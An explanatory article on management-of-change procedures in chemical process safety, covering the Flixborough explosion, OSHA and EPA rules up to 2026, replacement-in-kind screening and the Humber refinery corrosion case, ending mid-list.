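# Management of change procedures in chemical process safety

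## What management of change is and how the Flixborough disaster led to it

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure for reviewing, authorizing and recording an alteration to a hazardous process before anyone makes it. Chemical plants and oil refineries are its main users. Suppose a supervisor wants to fit a different type of valve, run a reactor ten degrees hotter, or operate for a month with one pump out of service. Under MOC, the supervisor first writes a proposal. People who know the process then look for how the change could cause an accident, an authorized manager approves or refuses it, and the plant updates its drawings, instructions and training to match. MOC does not apply to a replacement in kind, which is one that satisfies the original design specification, such as a new gasket of the same material and rating.

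Engineers design a plant for particular chemicals, pressures and temperatures, and their calculations hold for that arrangement. Management of change is needed because a later alteration can invalidate those calculations without visibly affecting how the plant runs, sometimes for months.

In process safety, a process is any activity involving a hazardous chemical, whether making, using, storing or moving it around the site. The design specification sets out what each part must consist of and what it must withstand. Safe operating limits are the upper and lower bounds of temperature, pressure, flow, level and composition within which the process should run. Both belong in the plant's process safety information, the written record of its chemicals, technology, equipment and design limits. Reviewers judge proposed changes against this record.

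A safeguard is a device, system or action that interrupts an accident sequence or limits its consequences, such as a relief valve or an operator shutting off a pump when an alarm sounds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distinguishes active measures such as alarms, which need mechanical or other energy to detect and respond to a deviation, from administrative controls, which are written procedures. A process hazard analysis is a structured team study of what could go wrong in a process and which safeguards would stop it. The team can only work from the information it has, so *29 CFR 1910.119* requires the employer to compile the process safety information first. This rule comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety. OSHA calls the whole set of management duties on plants handling highly hazardous chemicals, including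 management of change (MOC), process safety management (PSM).

In the spring of 1974, no regulation required a British plant to carry out a management of change review before rebuilding part of a pressurised chemical process.

### The bypass at Flixborough

Nypro (UK) Limited ran a plant at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe in the east of England, that made caprolactam, the raw material for one type of nylon. One stage of production blew air through hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of six reactors. The cyclohexane was at 155°C, far above its normal boiling point, and only a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm² (nearly nine times atmospheric) kept it liquid. Any large leak would turn to vapour at once. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed from one to the next by gravity, through short pipes 28 inches in diameter. Each pipe contained a bellows, a folded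 section of thin steel that absorbs the expansion of hot metal.

A Court of Inquiry later sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses. Its findings, published as the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), are the main source for the following account. On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor. They shut the plant down, and the next morning the area's plant manager found a crack about six feet long in the reactor's outer shell. At a meeting that morning, staff decided to remove the fifth reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart with the remaining five.

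Only one person at the meeting, the engineer for that area, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone had found out why the reactor cracked or inspected the other five. The others considered the bypass a routine plumbing job. Nobody noticed that its two ends would be at different heights.

The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that it would carry the flow and checked that a straight pipe of that size would withstand the working pressure. But the openings were at different heights, so the workshop welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg and bolted it between the two existing bellows. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated the forces on the bent pipe or the bellows. Nobody consulted the relevant British Standard or the bellows maker's guide, which explicitly warned against putting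 two bellows out of line in one pipe without proper support. The area engineer sketched a support that would be bolted to the pipe's flanges and anchored to the reactor plinth, but nobody built it and he did not insist. The Court thought he was a reliable man with too much to do, preoccupied with the cause of the crack and the difficult job of removing a reactor.

Nypro's works engineer, who ought to have insisted, was a chartered mechanical engineer who had left early in the year, and the company was still looking for a successor. In the meantime, the services engineer, whose training was electrical, was coordinating the department. The general works manager and the managing director were both chemical engineers. Nypro knew about this weakness and had told its engineers that they could call a senior man at the National Coal Board, one of its two owners, if they had problems, but nobody called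 him. He told the Court that he would have kept the plant shut until someone had inspected the other reactors and explained the crack, which would have given Nypro several days to think about the pipe.

The workshop finished the pipe by the evening of 29 March, and the plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April. The Court accepted that nobody had knowingly risked other people's lives, but it had no doubt that the wish to restart production led those involved to overlook the danger.

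The bypass ran for two months without trouble. On 29 May the plant shut down to repair an unrelated leak, and on Saturday 1 June it was warming up again when, shortly before 4.53 pm, the bypass tore away and left two 28-inch holes. A flame or a hot surface ignited the vapour cloud, which exploded with the force of roughly 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, including all 18 in the control room, and injured 36 more. On a weekday the offices would also have been full. Outside the fence the police recorded 53 casualties, and a first survey found damage to 1,821 houses.

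### Why the pipe failed

Pressure inside a pipe pushes lengthwise as well as outward. A stiff pipe carries the lengthwise push in its own wall, but a bellows flexes lengthwise and carries almost none of it, so the push passes to whatever is bolted to the bellows. This thrust equals the pressure P times the effective cross-sectional area A of the bellows. If P is 8.8 kg/cm² and A is a plain 28-inch circle (about 3,970 cm²), the thrust is 35 tonnes. The folds of a bellows extend beyond its narrowest bore, so the effective area is nearer 4,300 cm², which gives the Court's figure of 38 tonnes. This force pressed inward on each end of the dog-leg.

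With the two ends level, the thrusts would have met head-on and cancelled. At Flixborough they ran along parallel lines, one higher than the other, and two equal and opposite forces on parallel lines try to rotate whatever lies between them. If the vertical gap is 2e, the turning moment is PA × 2e. Taking the gap as the 14-inch step between neighbouring reactors, that is roughly 13.5 tonne-metres. Something has to resist it, and the only things gripping the pipe were the bellows, which could do so only by pushing sideways on its ends. With a distance 2L between the centres of the bellows, the balance works out like this:

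PA × 2e = F × 2L, so F = PA × e/L

The sideways, or shear, force F was about 2.8 tonnes on each bellows. A bellows should carry no shear in normal service. The same forces were also bending the pipe, most severely at the mitres, the angled welds where it changed direction.

Four horizontal steel scaffold poles lay under the assembly, two beneath the flanges and two beneath the level stretches of the dog-leg. The fitters had put them there to take the weight while they tightened the bolts, and the poles were probably adequate for that. Under pressure, however, the turning moment pushed the lower end of the pipe down and the upper end up. At the lower end, the only resistance came from a tube spanning six and a half feet between other scaffold tubes. The poles could not hold the upper end down, and nothing stopped the assembly from moving sideways. One witness had seen the pipe lift slightly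 off its poles under pressure, but nobody thought anything was wrong.

Engineers in 1974 knew that the arrangement was wrong but not at what pressure it would fail, so the Court had replicas tested. The tests showed that an overloaded bellows "squirms", meaning that it distorts suddenly and permanently, though it may stay gas-tight. In a full-size replica, both bellows squirmed at 9.8 kg/cm², and neither burst until 14.6 kg/cm². The real bypass, however, had broken apart completely at a pressure that was almost certainly lower. D. E. Newland, an engineering professor at Sheffield, offered an explanation. When the lower bellows squirms, the pipe swings round and can move fast enough to fold at the lower mitre and tear off both bellows. Stiff bellows are more dangerous here than soft ones like the replica's, because they resist squirming until a higher pressure and then distort violently.

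| Pressure (kg/cm²) | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 8.8 | Normal working pressure |
| 9.0 | Nitrogen leak test before the April restart |
| about 9.2 | Peak on the morning of 1 June, with the plant not yet fully hot |
| 8.8 to 10.3 | Bellows squirm at 150°C, from softest to stiffest |
| 9.3, 9.9, 10.6 | Low, even and high probability that the pipe then folds up, at 150°C |
| 11.0 | Safety valves open |

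So the bypass could fail well before the safety valves opened. A strength test would probably have shown this. The British Standard called for testing with water at a pressure of at least 1.3 times the design pressure, which is 11.4 kg/cm² if "design pressure" means the working pressure and 14.3 if it means the safety-valve setting. The Court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly. That may be slightly overstated for a test at 11.4, since cold bellows in the laboratory squirmed at between 11.2 and 11.6, but even a squirm would have been hard to miss. Nypro tested only for leaks, using compressed gas, which is dangerous if the pipe bursts.

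It is less clear why the pipe failed on 1 June and not before. The Court thought the pressure had probably risen to about 9.2 again that afternoon, this time with the reactors on either side near full temperature, a combination the bypass had not been exposed to before. The chance of failure under those conditions was still low by Newland's figures. The Court acknowledged this and said it would have accepted any more likely explanation.

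Nypro's consultants argued instead that a nearby 8-inch pipe, found afterwards with a 50-inch split, had burst first and that a small explosion had then knocked the bypass down. The Court rejected this because it required a long series of events, most of them individually improbable. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, still allows that a fire on that pipe may have been the cause.

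Ralph King, an industrial chemist, later proposed a theory that has held up better. According to Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, King suggested that water lying in the system met hot cyclohexane and flashed to steam. Experiments commissioned by HSE in 2000 found that this could suddenly raise the pressure by almost 4 bar (a bar is about 1 kg/cm²), enough to exceed the safety-valve setting during a start-up. This would explain the timing of the disaster, but it does not excuse the bypass, because King himself thought a properly built plant would probably have survived the surge.

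### What the Court recommended, and what it left out

The Court found that the plant was well designed and built, and attributed the disaster to "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It concluded that any modification should be designed, constructed, tested and maintained to the same standards as the original plant, a rule that is still the core of MOC. It also wanted a person recognised as competent by "the appropriate authority" to inspect and test every hazardous pressure system after a significant modification and before restart. This would have given a regulator some say over who checked the work, but none over whether the firm should make the modification. The Court also asked the government to extend the existing rules on modified steam boilers to pressure systems holding hazardous materials, and to make testing with water compulsory. On the vacant post, it advised special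 care over any decision that the holder would normally have taken or advised on.

These recommendations depend on people knowing when they are modifying something. The people at the meeting of 28 March did not think they were designing anything. Telling them to design to the original standard would have helped only if something had first made them treat the pipe as a design problem, and the Court proposed no procedure for that. Turney notes this gap in *Flixborough*, a review written forty years after the disaster, and finds the first call for a change-review system in a 1975 article in issue 1 of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, a British journal of process accidents. The article called for every works to have a system for checking spending proposals, "however small", for wrong materials and for unforeseen effects on relief, trip and other safety systems. It also called for minor modifications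 and changes to operating procedures to go through a hazard and operability study, a methodical form of process hazard analysis that the chemical company ICI was already using on new plants.

Turney believes that such a system, together with the Court's measures, would almost certainly have prevented the explosion. That seems right, provided that someone in the review understood bellows. If the only reviewers had been the people who attended the meeting of 28 March, the review would have had no more mechanical engineering expertise than the meeting did.

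The bypass was the last of several changes, none of which anyone had examined for its effect on safety. The fifth reactor cracked because staff had earlier sprayed it with cooling water to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the water had attacked the steel. According to Turney, staff switched off the reactor stirrers late in 1973 to save power during a miners' overtime ban and never switched them back on. Some who favour the water theory think this contributed to the disaster. Nypro had also lost its works engineer, a change it did not choose.

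### From Flixborough to a legal duty

The government responded to the report in the House of Commons on 12 May 1975. Harold Walker, the junior employment minister, admitted that he was "astonished to learn" that pressurised processes of this kind were apparently not covered by any regulations (Hansard, 1975). He promised to introduce some, and pointed to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which had come into force since the explosion and gave the authorities wide powers, including licensing individual plants. An expert committee on major hazards was already at work. According to Turney, this led to British regulations that required sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances to notify the authorities, a forerunner of the European law that followed.

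That law is popularly called the Seveso Directive, after a toxic release in Italy in 1976. Under Article 6 of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982), a manufacturer planning a modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards must revise its safety measures and, "if necessary", tell the authorities in advance. Under Article 9, a modification with important implications for those hazards counts as a new industrial activity. The manufacturer's duty is to inform the authority, and neither article makes it wait for consent. The directive's successor has a separate article on the subject, *Modification of an installation, an establishment or a storage facility* (2008), which also covers changes in the nature or quantity of the dangerous substances.

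The United States adopted MOC requirements after different accidents. In December 1984 methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), which introduced the American rule, puts the death toll at more than 2,000. OSHA examined the American makers and users of the same chemical and found that its own standards did not address the precautions needed to prevent a catastrophic release. The standards dealt mostly with routine daily exposure, and their emergency provisions were written for spills. Then in August 1985 a release at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people, and OSHA began a programme of special inspections at a small number of chemical plants.

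Those inspections shaped the law more than any single accident did. OSHA concluded that its inspectors had to examine a plant's management systems as well as its hardware. The programme's report also argued against specification standards, which prescribe the equipment a plant must have, because they "tend to freeze technology" and might reduce the effort employers put into safety. It recommended performance standards for the overall management of a plant. MOC fits that approach well because no regulator could have foreseen a 20-inch dog-leg between two 28-inch bellows and written a specification to cover it, but a regulator can require a firm to have a procedure that catches such things. The drawback is that a great deal then depends on the firm's judgment.

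Industry was moving the same way. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up its Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985, and the American Petroleum Institute published a recommended practice on managing process hazards in 1990. In October 1989, an explosion at the Phillips 66 plastics complex in Pasadena, Texas, killed 24 people, by OSHA's count. Another at an ARCO Chemical plant near Houston killed 17 on 5 July 1990. Twelve days later, OSHA published its proposed rule, which included MOC. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* traced the whole effort to the Phillips accident. OSHA's account starts with Bhopal, and the inspection programme supports that account, so Phillips and ARCO probably affected the rule's urgency more than its contents. OSHA does not present any of these accidents as a failure to control a change, and its history mentions Flixborough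 only as one of the disasters behind the Seveso Directive.

Congress then ordered OSHA, in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 15 November 1990, to issue a chemical process safety standard, and listed fourteen things the standard must require of employers. The twelfth was a safety review before the start-up of any new or modified equipment, and the thirteenth was written procedures to manage change to process chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities. OSHA published the final rule on 24 February 1992, after two rounds of hearings and almost 4,000 pages of testimony, and it took effect on 26 May.

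## What US law requires of the firm

The MOC duty that took effect in May 1992 is set out in fewer than 200 words in paragraph (l) of the federal process safety rule. The employer must have a written procedure, consider five matters before any change, train the people whose work the change affects, and update the plant's records. The employer approves changes itself, without filing them with OSHA or needing its approval, though an inspector can examine a change afterwards.

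### Which plants the rule covers

The current text of the rule, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers a process that involves a chemical on OSHA's list in at least the threshold quantity for that chemical. It also covers a process with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, in one location, of a highly flammable gas or of a flammable liquid with a flashpoint below 100°F (37.8°C). The flashpoint is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite. Interconnected vessels count as a single process, so a firm cannot get under the threshold by dividing its stock between linked tanks.

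The rule has several exemptions. Fuel that a workplace burns for its own use, such as propane for heating, is exempt unless the fuel is part of a process containing another highly hazardous chemical. Flammable liquids in tanks at roughly atmospheric pressure are also exempt if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration, so a large petrol store can be exempt. The rule also excludes retail sites, oil and gas drilling, and remote sites with no permanent staff.

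The rule would have covered the Flixborough reactors. Cyclohexane ignites about as easily as petrol, and the plant held far more than 10,000 pounds of it. The tank exemption would not have applied to Nypro, because the liquid was under pressure and well above its normal boiling point.

Small firms get no exemption. OSHA asked about this in 1990, and most who answered thought the danger depends on the quantity of chemical, not the size of the business. PolicyRisk (2026), summarising a Labor Department notice, gives an official estimate that the standard has 8,970 respondents and that its paperwork takes them about 2.27 million hours a year in total, or roughly 250 hours each. MOC accounts for only part of that time.

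### The clause, step by step

Paragraph (l)(1) requires the employer to "establish and implement" written procedures for managing changes to a process's chemicals, technology and equipment, to the way people operate it, and to the surrounding facility if they affect the process. Replacements in kind are exempt. Some reorganizations and staffing changes also count, according to a 2009 OSHA memorandum described in Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*. A firm that writes procedures but doesn't follow them is breaking the rule.

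Paragraph (l)(2) lists the five matters that the firm must address "prior to any change". Suppose again that a supervisor wants to run a reactor ten degrees hotter:

1. **The technical basis for the change.** The supervisor has to explain the reason for running hotter and why the reactor and its cooling system can cope.
2. **Its impact on safety and health.** At the higher temperature the reaction might, for example, produce gas faster than the relief valve can release it.
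3. **Modifications to operating procedures.** Operators will need new temperature settings, and perhaps a new temperature at which to shut the reactor down.
4. **The necessary time period.** The firm has to decide whether this is a three-week trial or a permanent change.
5. **Authorization requirements.** The firm has to settle whose approval the change needs.

Paragraph (l) requires the firm to address these matters but sets no level of risk at which it must refuse the change. A firm that considers a change, concludes that it slightly increases the risk, and goes ahead anyway does not violate the paragraph by doing so. However, a separate law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

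Under (l)(3), the employer must inform and train the people who operate the process, as well as maintenance workers and contractors whose tasks the change affects, before the changed part starts up. Under (l)(4) and (l)(5), the employer must update the process safety information and the operating procedures if the change makes them out of date.

The last two duties have no deadline, though other parts of the rule partly make up for this. If a modification is significant enough to require a change in the process safety information, the employer must carry out a pre-startup safety review and confirm, before hazardous chemicals enter the process, that adequate procedures are in place. The employer must also certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate. The process safety information has no such annual check, so reviewers of later changes could unknowingly work from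 an outdated drawing until the firm's next internal audit, which may be three years away.

### What the rule leaves to the firm

Paragraph (l) is much looser than the rule's requirements for a process hazard analysis. For that analysis, the rule lists six acceptable methods and allows any appropriate equivalent. The employer must use a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including someone who knows the process and someone who knows the method. The employer must also resolve the team's recommendations, document how it did so, and keep the analysis for the life of the process.

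The MOC clause contains none of these requirements. The firm chooses the method and depth of the review and the number of people who take part. It also decides who signs, and nothing in the clause prevents the person who proposed a change from approving it. On the wording alone, one engineer with a one-page form could satisfy (l)(2). The clause does not expressly require a record of each review, although a firm without one would find it hard to show an inspector that the review took place.

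There is a practical case for this looseness. The same clause has to cover both a different type of valve and a rebuilt reactor, and a full team study of every small change would overwhelm a plant's engineers. Most of the firms that commented on the draft wanted this kind of flexibility. Ashland Petroleum also favoured the less detailed approach, but told OSHA that its own staff had been divided between that and "a desire for specificity".

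OSHA publishes nonbinding advice on how to comply in an appendix to the standard, *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*. The appendix neither adds to the standard's requirements nor removes any, and a firm can meet them without following its examples.

The employer must consult employees and their representatives on the "conduct and development" of process hazard analyses, but only on the development of the other elements of process safety management, including MOC. It must therefore consult them on the design of its MOC procedure, but need not do so on each decision made under it. Employees can also see the information that the rule requires the employer to develop.

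The employer must also evaluate its own compliance with the rule at least every three years. OSHA had proposed that a team do this, but some commenters, including Monsanto and ARCO Chemical, replied that a team might not be necessary. OSHA instead required at least one person "knowledgeable in the process", who can be an employee of the firm.

### What commenters objected to

US agencies publish each rule with a preamble that summarises the comments they received and responds to them. In the 1992 preamble, OSHA called managing change one of the most important parts of a process safety programme, because many of the incidents it had reviewed resulted from some change to the process. It gave Flixborough as an example. Commenters widely supported having an MOC clause and objected mostly to its scope.

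The first draft exempted "replacement in kind" without defining it. Johnson Wax asked for a definition. Exxon supplied one and explained that a replacement should not have to be the same brand and model number. OSHA adopted Exxon's wording almost exactly. This makes engineering sense, since a pump from another maker may be just as good, but the exemption is then only as sound as the firm's own design specification.

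Air Products and Chemicals objected that the draft covered only physical changes and argued that a new operating procedure deserved the same scrutiny as new piping. OSHA thought another part of the clause already covered this, but added the word "procedures" to remove any doubt. On this point the rule goes further than the list Congress gave OSHA in 1990, which did not mention changes to procedures.

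Two other commenters, Amoco and the American Iron and Steel Institute, wanted the clause narrowed. They worried that "changes to facilities" would include changes to the building around a process. A steelworks building can be very large, and most alterations to it do not affect the chemicals inside. OSHA agreed and limited the phrase to facilities "that affect a covered process".

The only real disagreement was over training. Several commenters wanted the requirement to cover only operators. OSHA refused because maintenance or contract workers who don't know about a change could cause an accident by doing their jobs as before. It did agree to change the timing. The draft required training before the "implementation" of a change, but the final rule requires it before start-up, so a firm can train its staff during construction.

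The five matters in (l)(2) are the core of the clause, and nobody commented on them. Nobody commented on the two updating duties either.

OSHA's discussion of the MOC clause does not mention agency approval either, whether as a request from a union, a firm or anyone else, or as an idea of its own. The closest the rulemaking came was considering whether a plant holding enough of a listed chemical should have to tell the local OSHA office its location. Supporters included ARCO Chemical and the Food and Allied Service Trades, a trade union body. Others thought the requirement would be an unnecessary burden. Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, said that OSHA should first work out what it would do with the information. OSHA dropped the idea because firms already had to report similar information under other laws. Since OSHA did not want a separate list of the plants,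 it was unlikely to ask for a report of every modification made at them.

The draft required firms to keep a "certification" of each equipment inspection. Several objected even to this word because it could suggest an assurance by a third party, and OSHA changed it to "document".

The broadest criticism came from the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations for the president. It suggested letting each firm use its hazard analysis to decide which of the other requirements it needed, which could have made MOC optional at some plants. OSHA replied that Congress's list of required elements did not allow this. The budget office also doubted OSHA's forecast that, after five years, the standard would cut injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic incidents by at least 80%. OSHA defended the figure partly by pointing to similar percentages in its forecasts for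 other rules, which is weak support. It also cited one company's experience with a comprehensive safety programme.

### EPA's parallel rule

The law that ordered OSHA to write its standard also gave EPA the power to regulate accidental releases, and required EPA to coordinate its requirements with OSHA's. In 1996 EPA issued its Risk Management Program, which is concerned with the surrounding community and the environment as well as the site. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) sets out how the programme sorts processes into three levels:

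- Program 1 has minimal requirements. It is for processes with no accidental release affecting people or places off the site in the past five years, and with no homes, schools or similar places within reach of the worst-case release.
- Program 3 has the most requirements. It is for processes that do not qualify for Program 1 and that either come under OSHA's standard or belong to certain industries.
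- Program 2 is for everything else, often simpler processes at smaller businesses.

Only Program 3 includes an MOC duty, at 40 CFR 68.75. EPA calls the Program 3 prevention requirements "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's standard. In the EPA text reproduced in *Management of change*, by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the paragraphs on training and updating match OSHA's except for the cross-references. A firm subject to both rules can therefore normally use one MOC procedure for both. No MOC duty applies to a Program 2 process under either rule, because a process covered by OSHA's standard would be in Program 3.

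Unlike OSHA, EPA requires every covered site to submit a risk management plan summarising its programme. EPA therefore knows where the plants are and broadly how they manage their hazards. But the plan is not an application to make a change, and under 68.75, as under OSHA's clause, the firm authorizes its own changes.

### Where the two rules stand in 2026

EPA added accident-prevention requirements to its programme in 2017, rescinded most of them in 2019, and added a new set in March 2024. The 2024 rule covered, among other things, the analysis of safer technologies, outside audits and employee participation. On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to rescind or cut back much of it. The agency wants to bring its requirements back into line with OSHA's and to remove burdens where it sees no specific data showing that they reduce accidents. It estimates savings of about $235 million to $240 million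 a year, mostly because firms would no longer have to implement safer technologies.

EPA's proposed revisions do not change the requirements until the agency issues a final rule, which it had not done by 7 August 2026. On that date, the law firm Spencer Fane noted in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that the comment period had closed, and said it expected a final rule later in the year.

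The proposal would amend seven sections of the Program 3 requirements, but not section 68.75. It could still affect MOC through the outside audits, which check whether a firm's safety procedures, including MOC, are adequate and whether its staff follow them. EPA has proposed either abolishing these audits at once or keeping them for ten years, only for sites that have had two serious accidental releases within five years. Either option would reduce outside review of how firms handle changes, though even under the 2024 rule the auditor cannot approve or block a change.

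OSHA has been considering a revision of its own standard for longer. Reed Smith's *OSHA PSM Rule Revisions Revived* says changes have been "on the horizon" for almost a decade, with federal interest rising and falling between administrations. In September 2025 OSHA moved the project to its list of long-term actions, as J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reported. It was still there in the 2026 agenda. According to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*, that label means OSHA expects to take no new regulatory step within twelve months. OSHA has not published a proposed text, and the wording of paragraph (l) has hardly changed since 1992.

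## Deciding whether something counts as a change

Paragraph (l) applies only to changes, so its duties depend on first deciding whether a proposal is a change, a step practitioners call screening. If the answer is no, nobody has to consider the technical basis or the effect on safety, and the work goes ahead as ordinary maintenance or operation. Olsen (2022), in *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications*, warns that a review will not happen unless someone first identifies the need for it. That person is often a plant engineer whose colleagues want the equipment running again.

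### The replacement-in-kind test

SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?* points out that OSHA and EPA defined only the exception to "change", a replacement that satisfies the design specification, and not "change" itself. The screener therefore has to find the specification for the item's position in the plant, list the properties it sets, such as material, size and pressure rating, and check the new item against each. Comparing the new part with the old one is a different test, because the old one may not have met the specification.

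Under the stricter definition in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Replacement-in-kind (RIK)*, a part that is not identical counts as a replacement in kind only if the specification expressly allows for it and it does not adversely affect the use of that item or of associated items. The last condition matters because specifications leave things out. AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Replacement in Kind* (2020), an insurer's guideline, gives the example of a valve whose stem rises as it opens. If the operating procedure is to open it by a set number of turns, replacing it with a valve of another design is a change, even if the pressure rating and material are the same.

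Changes to operating conditions are judged against the safe operating limits instead of the design specification. AXA XL counts raising the temperature within specified limits as a replacement in kind, so a supervisor who wants to run a reactor ten degrees hotter may not need a review. This depends on the limits having been set carefully. Hansen and Gammel (2008) say in *Management of Change* that operating procedures must include well-defined limits for all common tasks, so that staff can recognise a deviation that needs review.

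Most of the verdicts below follow AXA XL's examples or a longer list that Hansen and Gammel reprint from a 1998 article.

| Proposal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a worn pump with the same model | Not a change | Material, capacity, seal and motor all match, provided the maker has not altered the model |
| Fit a gasket of another material | Change, unless the specification allows that material | The process fluid may attack it |
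| Buy the same type of valve from a new supplier | Disputed | The federal test permits another brand that meets the specification, but some practitioners want a review |
| Raise the setpoint of a high-pressure alarm | Change | Operators get less time to respond |
| Edit the control software | Change | The plant may respond differently to a fault; moving an identical program to equivalent hardware is not a change |
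| Switch to a feedstock with more sulfur | Change if it exceeds the specified limit; disputed below that | Sulfur compounds can corrode steel |
| Revise a step in an operating procedure | Change | The federal rule covers procedures even where the equipment stays the same |
| Run an intermittent flow continuously | Change, unless the design allowed for it | Erosion and corrosion depend on how long the flow runs |
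| Reroute a pipe, keeping its material and diameter | Disputed | A plant and its regulator disagreed over the extra length |
| Lower a gas sensor on the same wall | Disputed | A plant and an EPA inspector disagreed over whether the sensor belonged to the system |

The last two cases come from *How to Effectively Manage Change* (Buyson and Green, 2012), which advises firms that use ammonia for refrigeration. A warehouse operator had to reroute an ammonia pipe while replacing the roof. The operator filled in an MOC form but concluded that this was a replacement in kind, because the pipe's material and diameter were the same and the safety systems, procedures and operating conditions were unaffected. A regulator disagreed because the new route made the pipe longer. Length alone seems a weak reason, but the regulator was probably right, because a new route can need different supports and put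 different loads on the pipe, as the Flixborough bypass did.

In the other case, a plant lowered its ammonia sensors on the manufacturer's advice, to detect leaks better. The plant saw no need for an MOC review because it was not altering the ammonia system, and the sensors' settings and the actions they triggered stayed the same. The EPA inspector counted the safety equipment as part of the system. Here too the inspector had the better argument, because a change meant to improve safety can still have side effects. Ammonia gas is lighter than air, but a cold release can stay near the floor, so a reviewer should check which sensor height is best.

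Buyson and Green conclude that any difference from what was there before should count as a change, which is stricter than the federal definition. Bill Lape, from the same consultancy, also lists equipment from a different manufacturer among the changes to manage. In a 2020 talk reported in *Managing Change*, Lape told refrigeration firms that no document would settle which replacements are in kind. Each plant has to decide for itself and be ready to justify the decision to an auditor.

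### When the specification is missing or out of date

Olsen describes an oil and gas site that replaced obsolete pressure transmitters on a high-pressure gas line. Staff assumed that the new ones were replacements in kind because they measured the same range of pressures. They missed that the new transmitters' bodies were rated to contain a different pressure, and several leaked. No instrument specialist had taken part in the decision.

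If the specification is missing, people tend to compare the new part with the one they just removed. That part may itself be an undocumented substitute, so a series of small differences can take the equipment far from its design without anyone seeing a large change. Taken literally, the federal definition rules out this comparison, because a part cannot satisfy a specification that nobody has. Lape's looser version requires the part to meet the design specification "if one exists".

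An outdated specification is harder to spot because the new part matches it, even though the process may now run hotter or carry a different fluid. AXA XL adds that staff may have adjusted the process to suit a worn part, so that even a correct new part behaves differently. Manufacturers also often change gasket materials, pressure ratings or installation instructions.

In a letter to a consultant, OSHA (2006) explained that employers need records of the original design and its later changes to judge any new proposal, especially where staff turnover is high. It said employers must keep MOC records about chemicals and equipment for the life of the process, but need to keep records of changes to procedures only until the next update of the process hazard analysis, at most five years later. If old equipment was built to codes no longer in general use, the employer must document which codes applied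 and that the equipment is still suitable, according to OSHA's compliance guidelines.

### The Humber refinery explosion

On Easter Monday, 16 April 2001, a pipe burst at an oil refinery that Conoco Limited, later ConocoPhillips, ran on the south bank of the Humber estuary in England. The six-inch-diameter pipe carried flammable gas, mostly ethane, propane and butane, from the top of a distillation column to two coolers. This account follows the Health and Safety Executive's *Public Report of the Fire and Explosion at the ConocoPhillips Humber Refinery*.

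The unit started up in 1981, and salts or similar deposits soon began to clog the coolers. Around November of that year, the refinery decided to wash the deposits out by injecting water into the gas pipe. Staff connected the water to an existing one-inch vent, 670 mm upstream of a right-angle elbow. They fitted nothing to disperse the water, so it entered as a jet. Using the vent meant little or no lost production, and HSE thought the job had the hallmarks of a "quick fix".

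The refinery already had an MOC procedure, which called for a technical memorandum describing the modification to go to a list of approvers, but nobody wrote one. The plant's designers had also warned that modifications could cause a leak and had recommended a procedure to control them.

The gas contained corrosive substances, but a layer of iron sulfide on the inside of the pipe protected the steel. The water washed this layer away along its path and around the outside of the elbow. The bare steel then corroded, thinning the wall from 7 to 8 mm to 0.3 mm at its thinnest point.

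How fast this happened depended largely on how often the water ran. HSE found evidence that it ran continuously from the early 1980s until 1995, when the refinery decided to use it only as needed or not at all. In 2000 or early 2001 it became continuous again. Neither change went through an MOC review, though by the second the refinery had an electronic MOC system that explicitly covered process changes. Nobody had defined "intermittent", so operators had no limit by which to recognise a change. The operating manual included an instruction to turn the water on at start-up but nothing about turning it off.

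The 1995 change should have slowed the corrosion, so it might look harmless. But the refinery kept poor records of the injection point from the start, and the operating team did not tell other departments when its use changed. Poor records and poor communication cost the refinery several chances to find the corrosion:

- In 1992 a company bulletin warned the refinery about steel pipes near water injection points. The corrosion engineer reviewed the gas systems with a continuous water wash but left this one out, because it was missing from the inspection database and staff believed it was out of service.
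- In 1994 inspectors found pitting at the injection point and recommended frequent checks. They did not examine the elbow, and nobody carried out the programme of checks they recommended.
- In 1996 the inspection department believed that someone had sealed off the injection point.
- In November 2000 a computer-based study of inspection priorities omitted it, because the coordinator thought the water line was permanently isolated. Including it would have tripled the thinning factor for the pipe. The software ranked the pipe as high risk anyway, and the refinery planned an inspection for July 2001.

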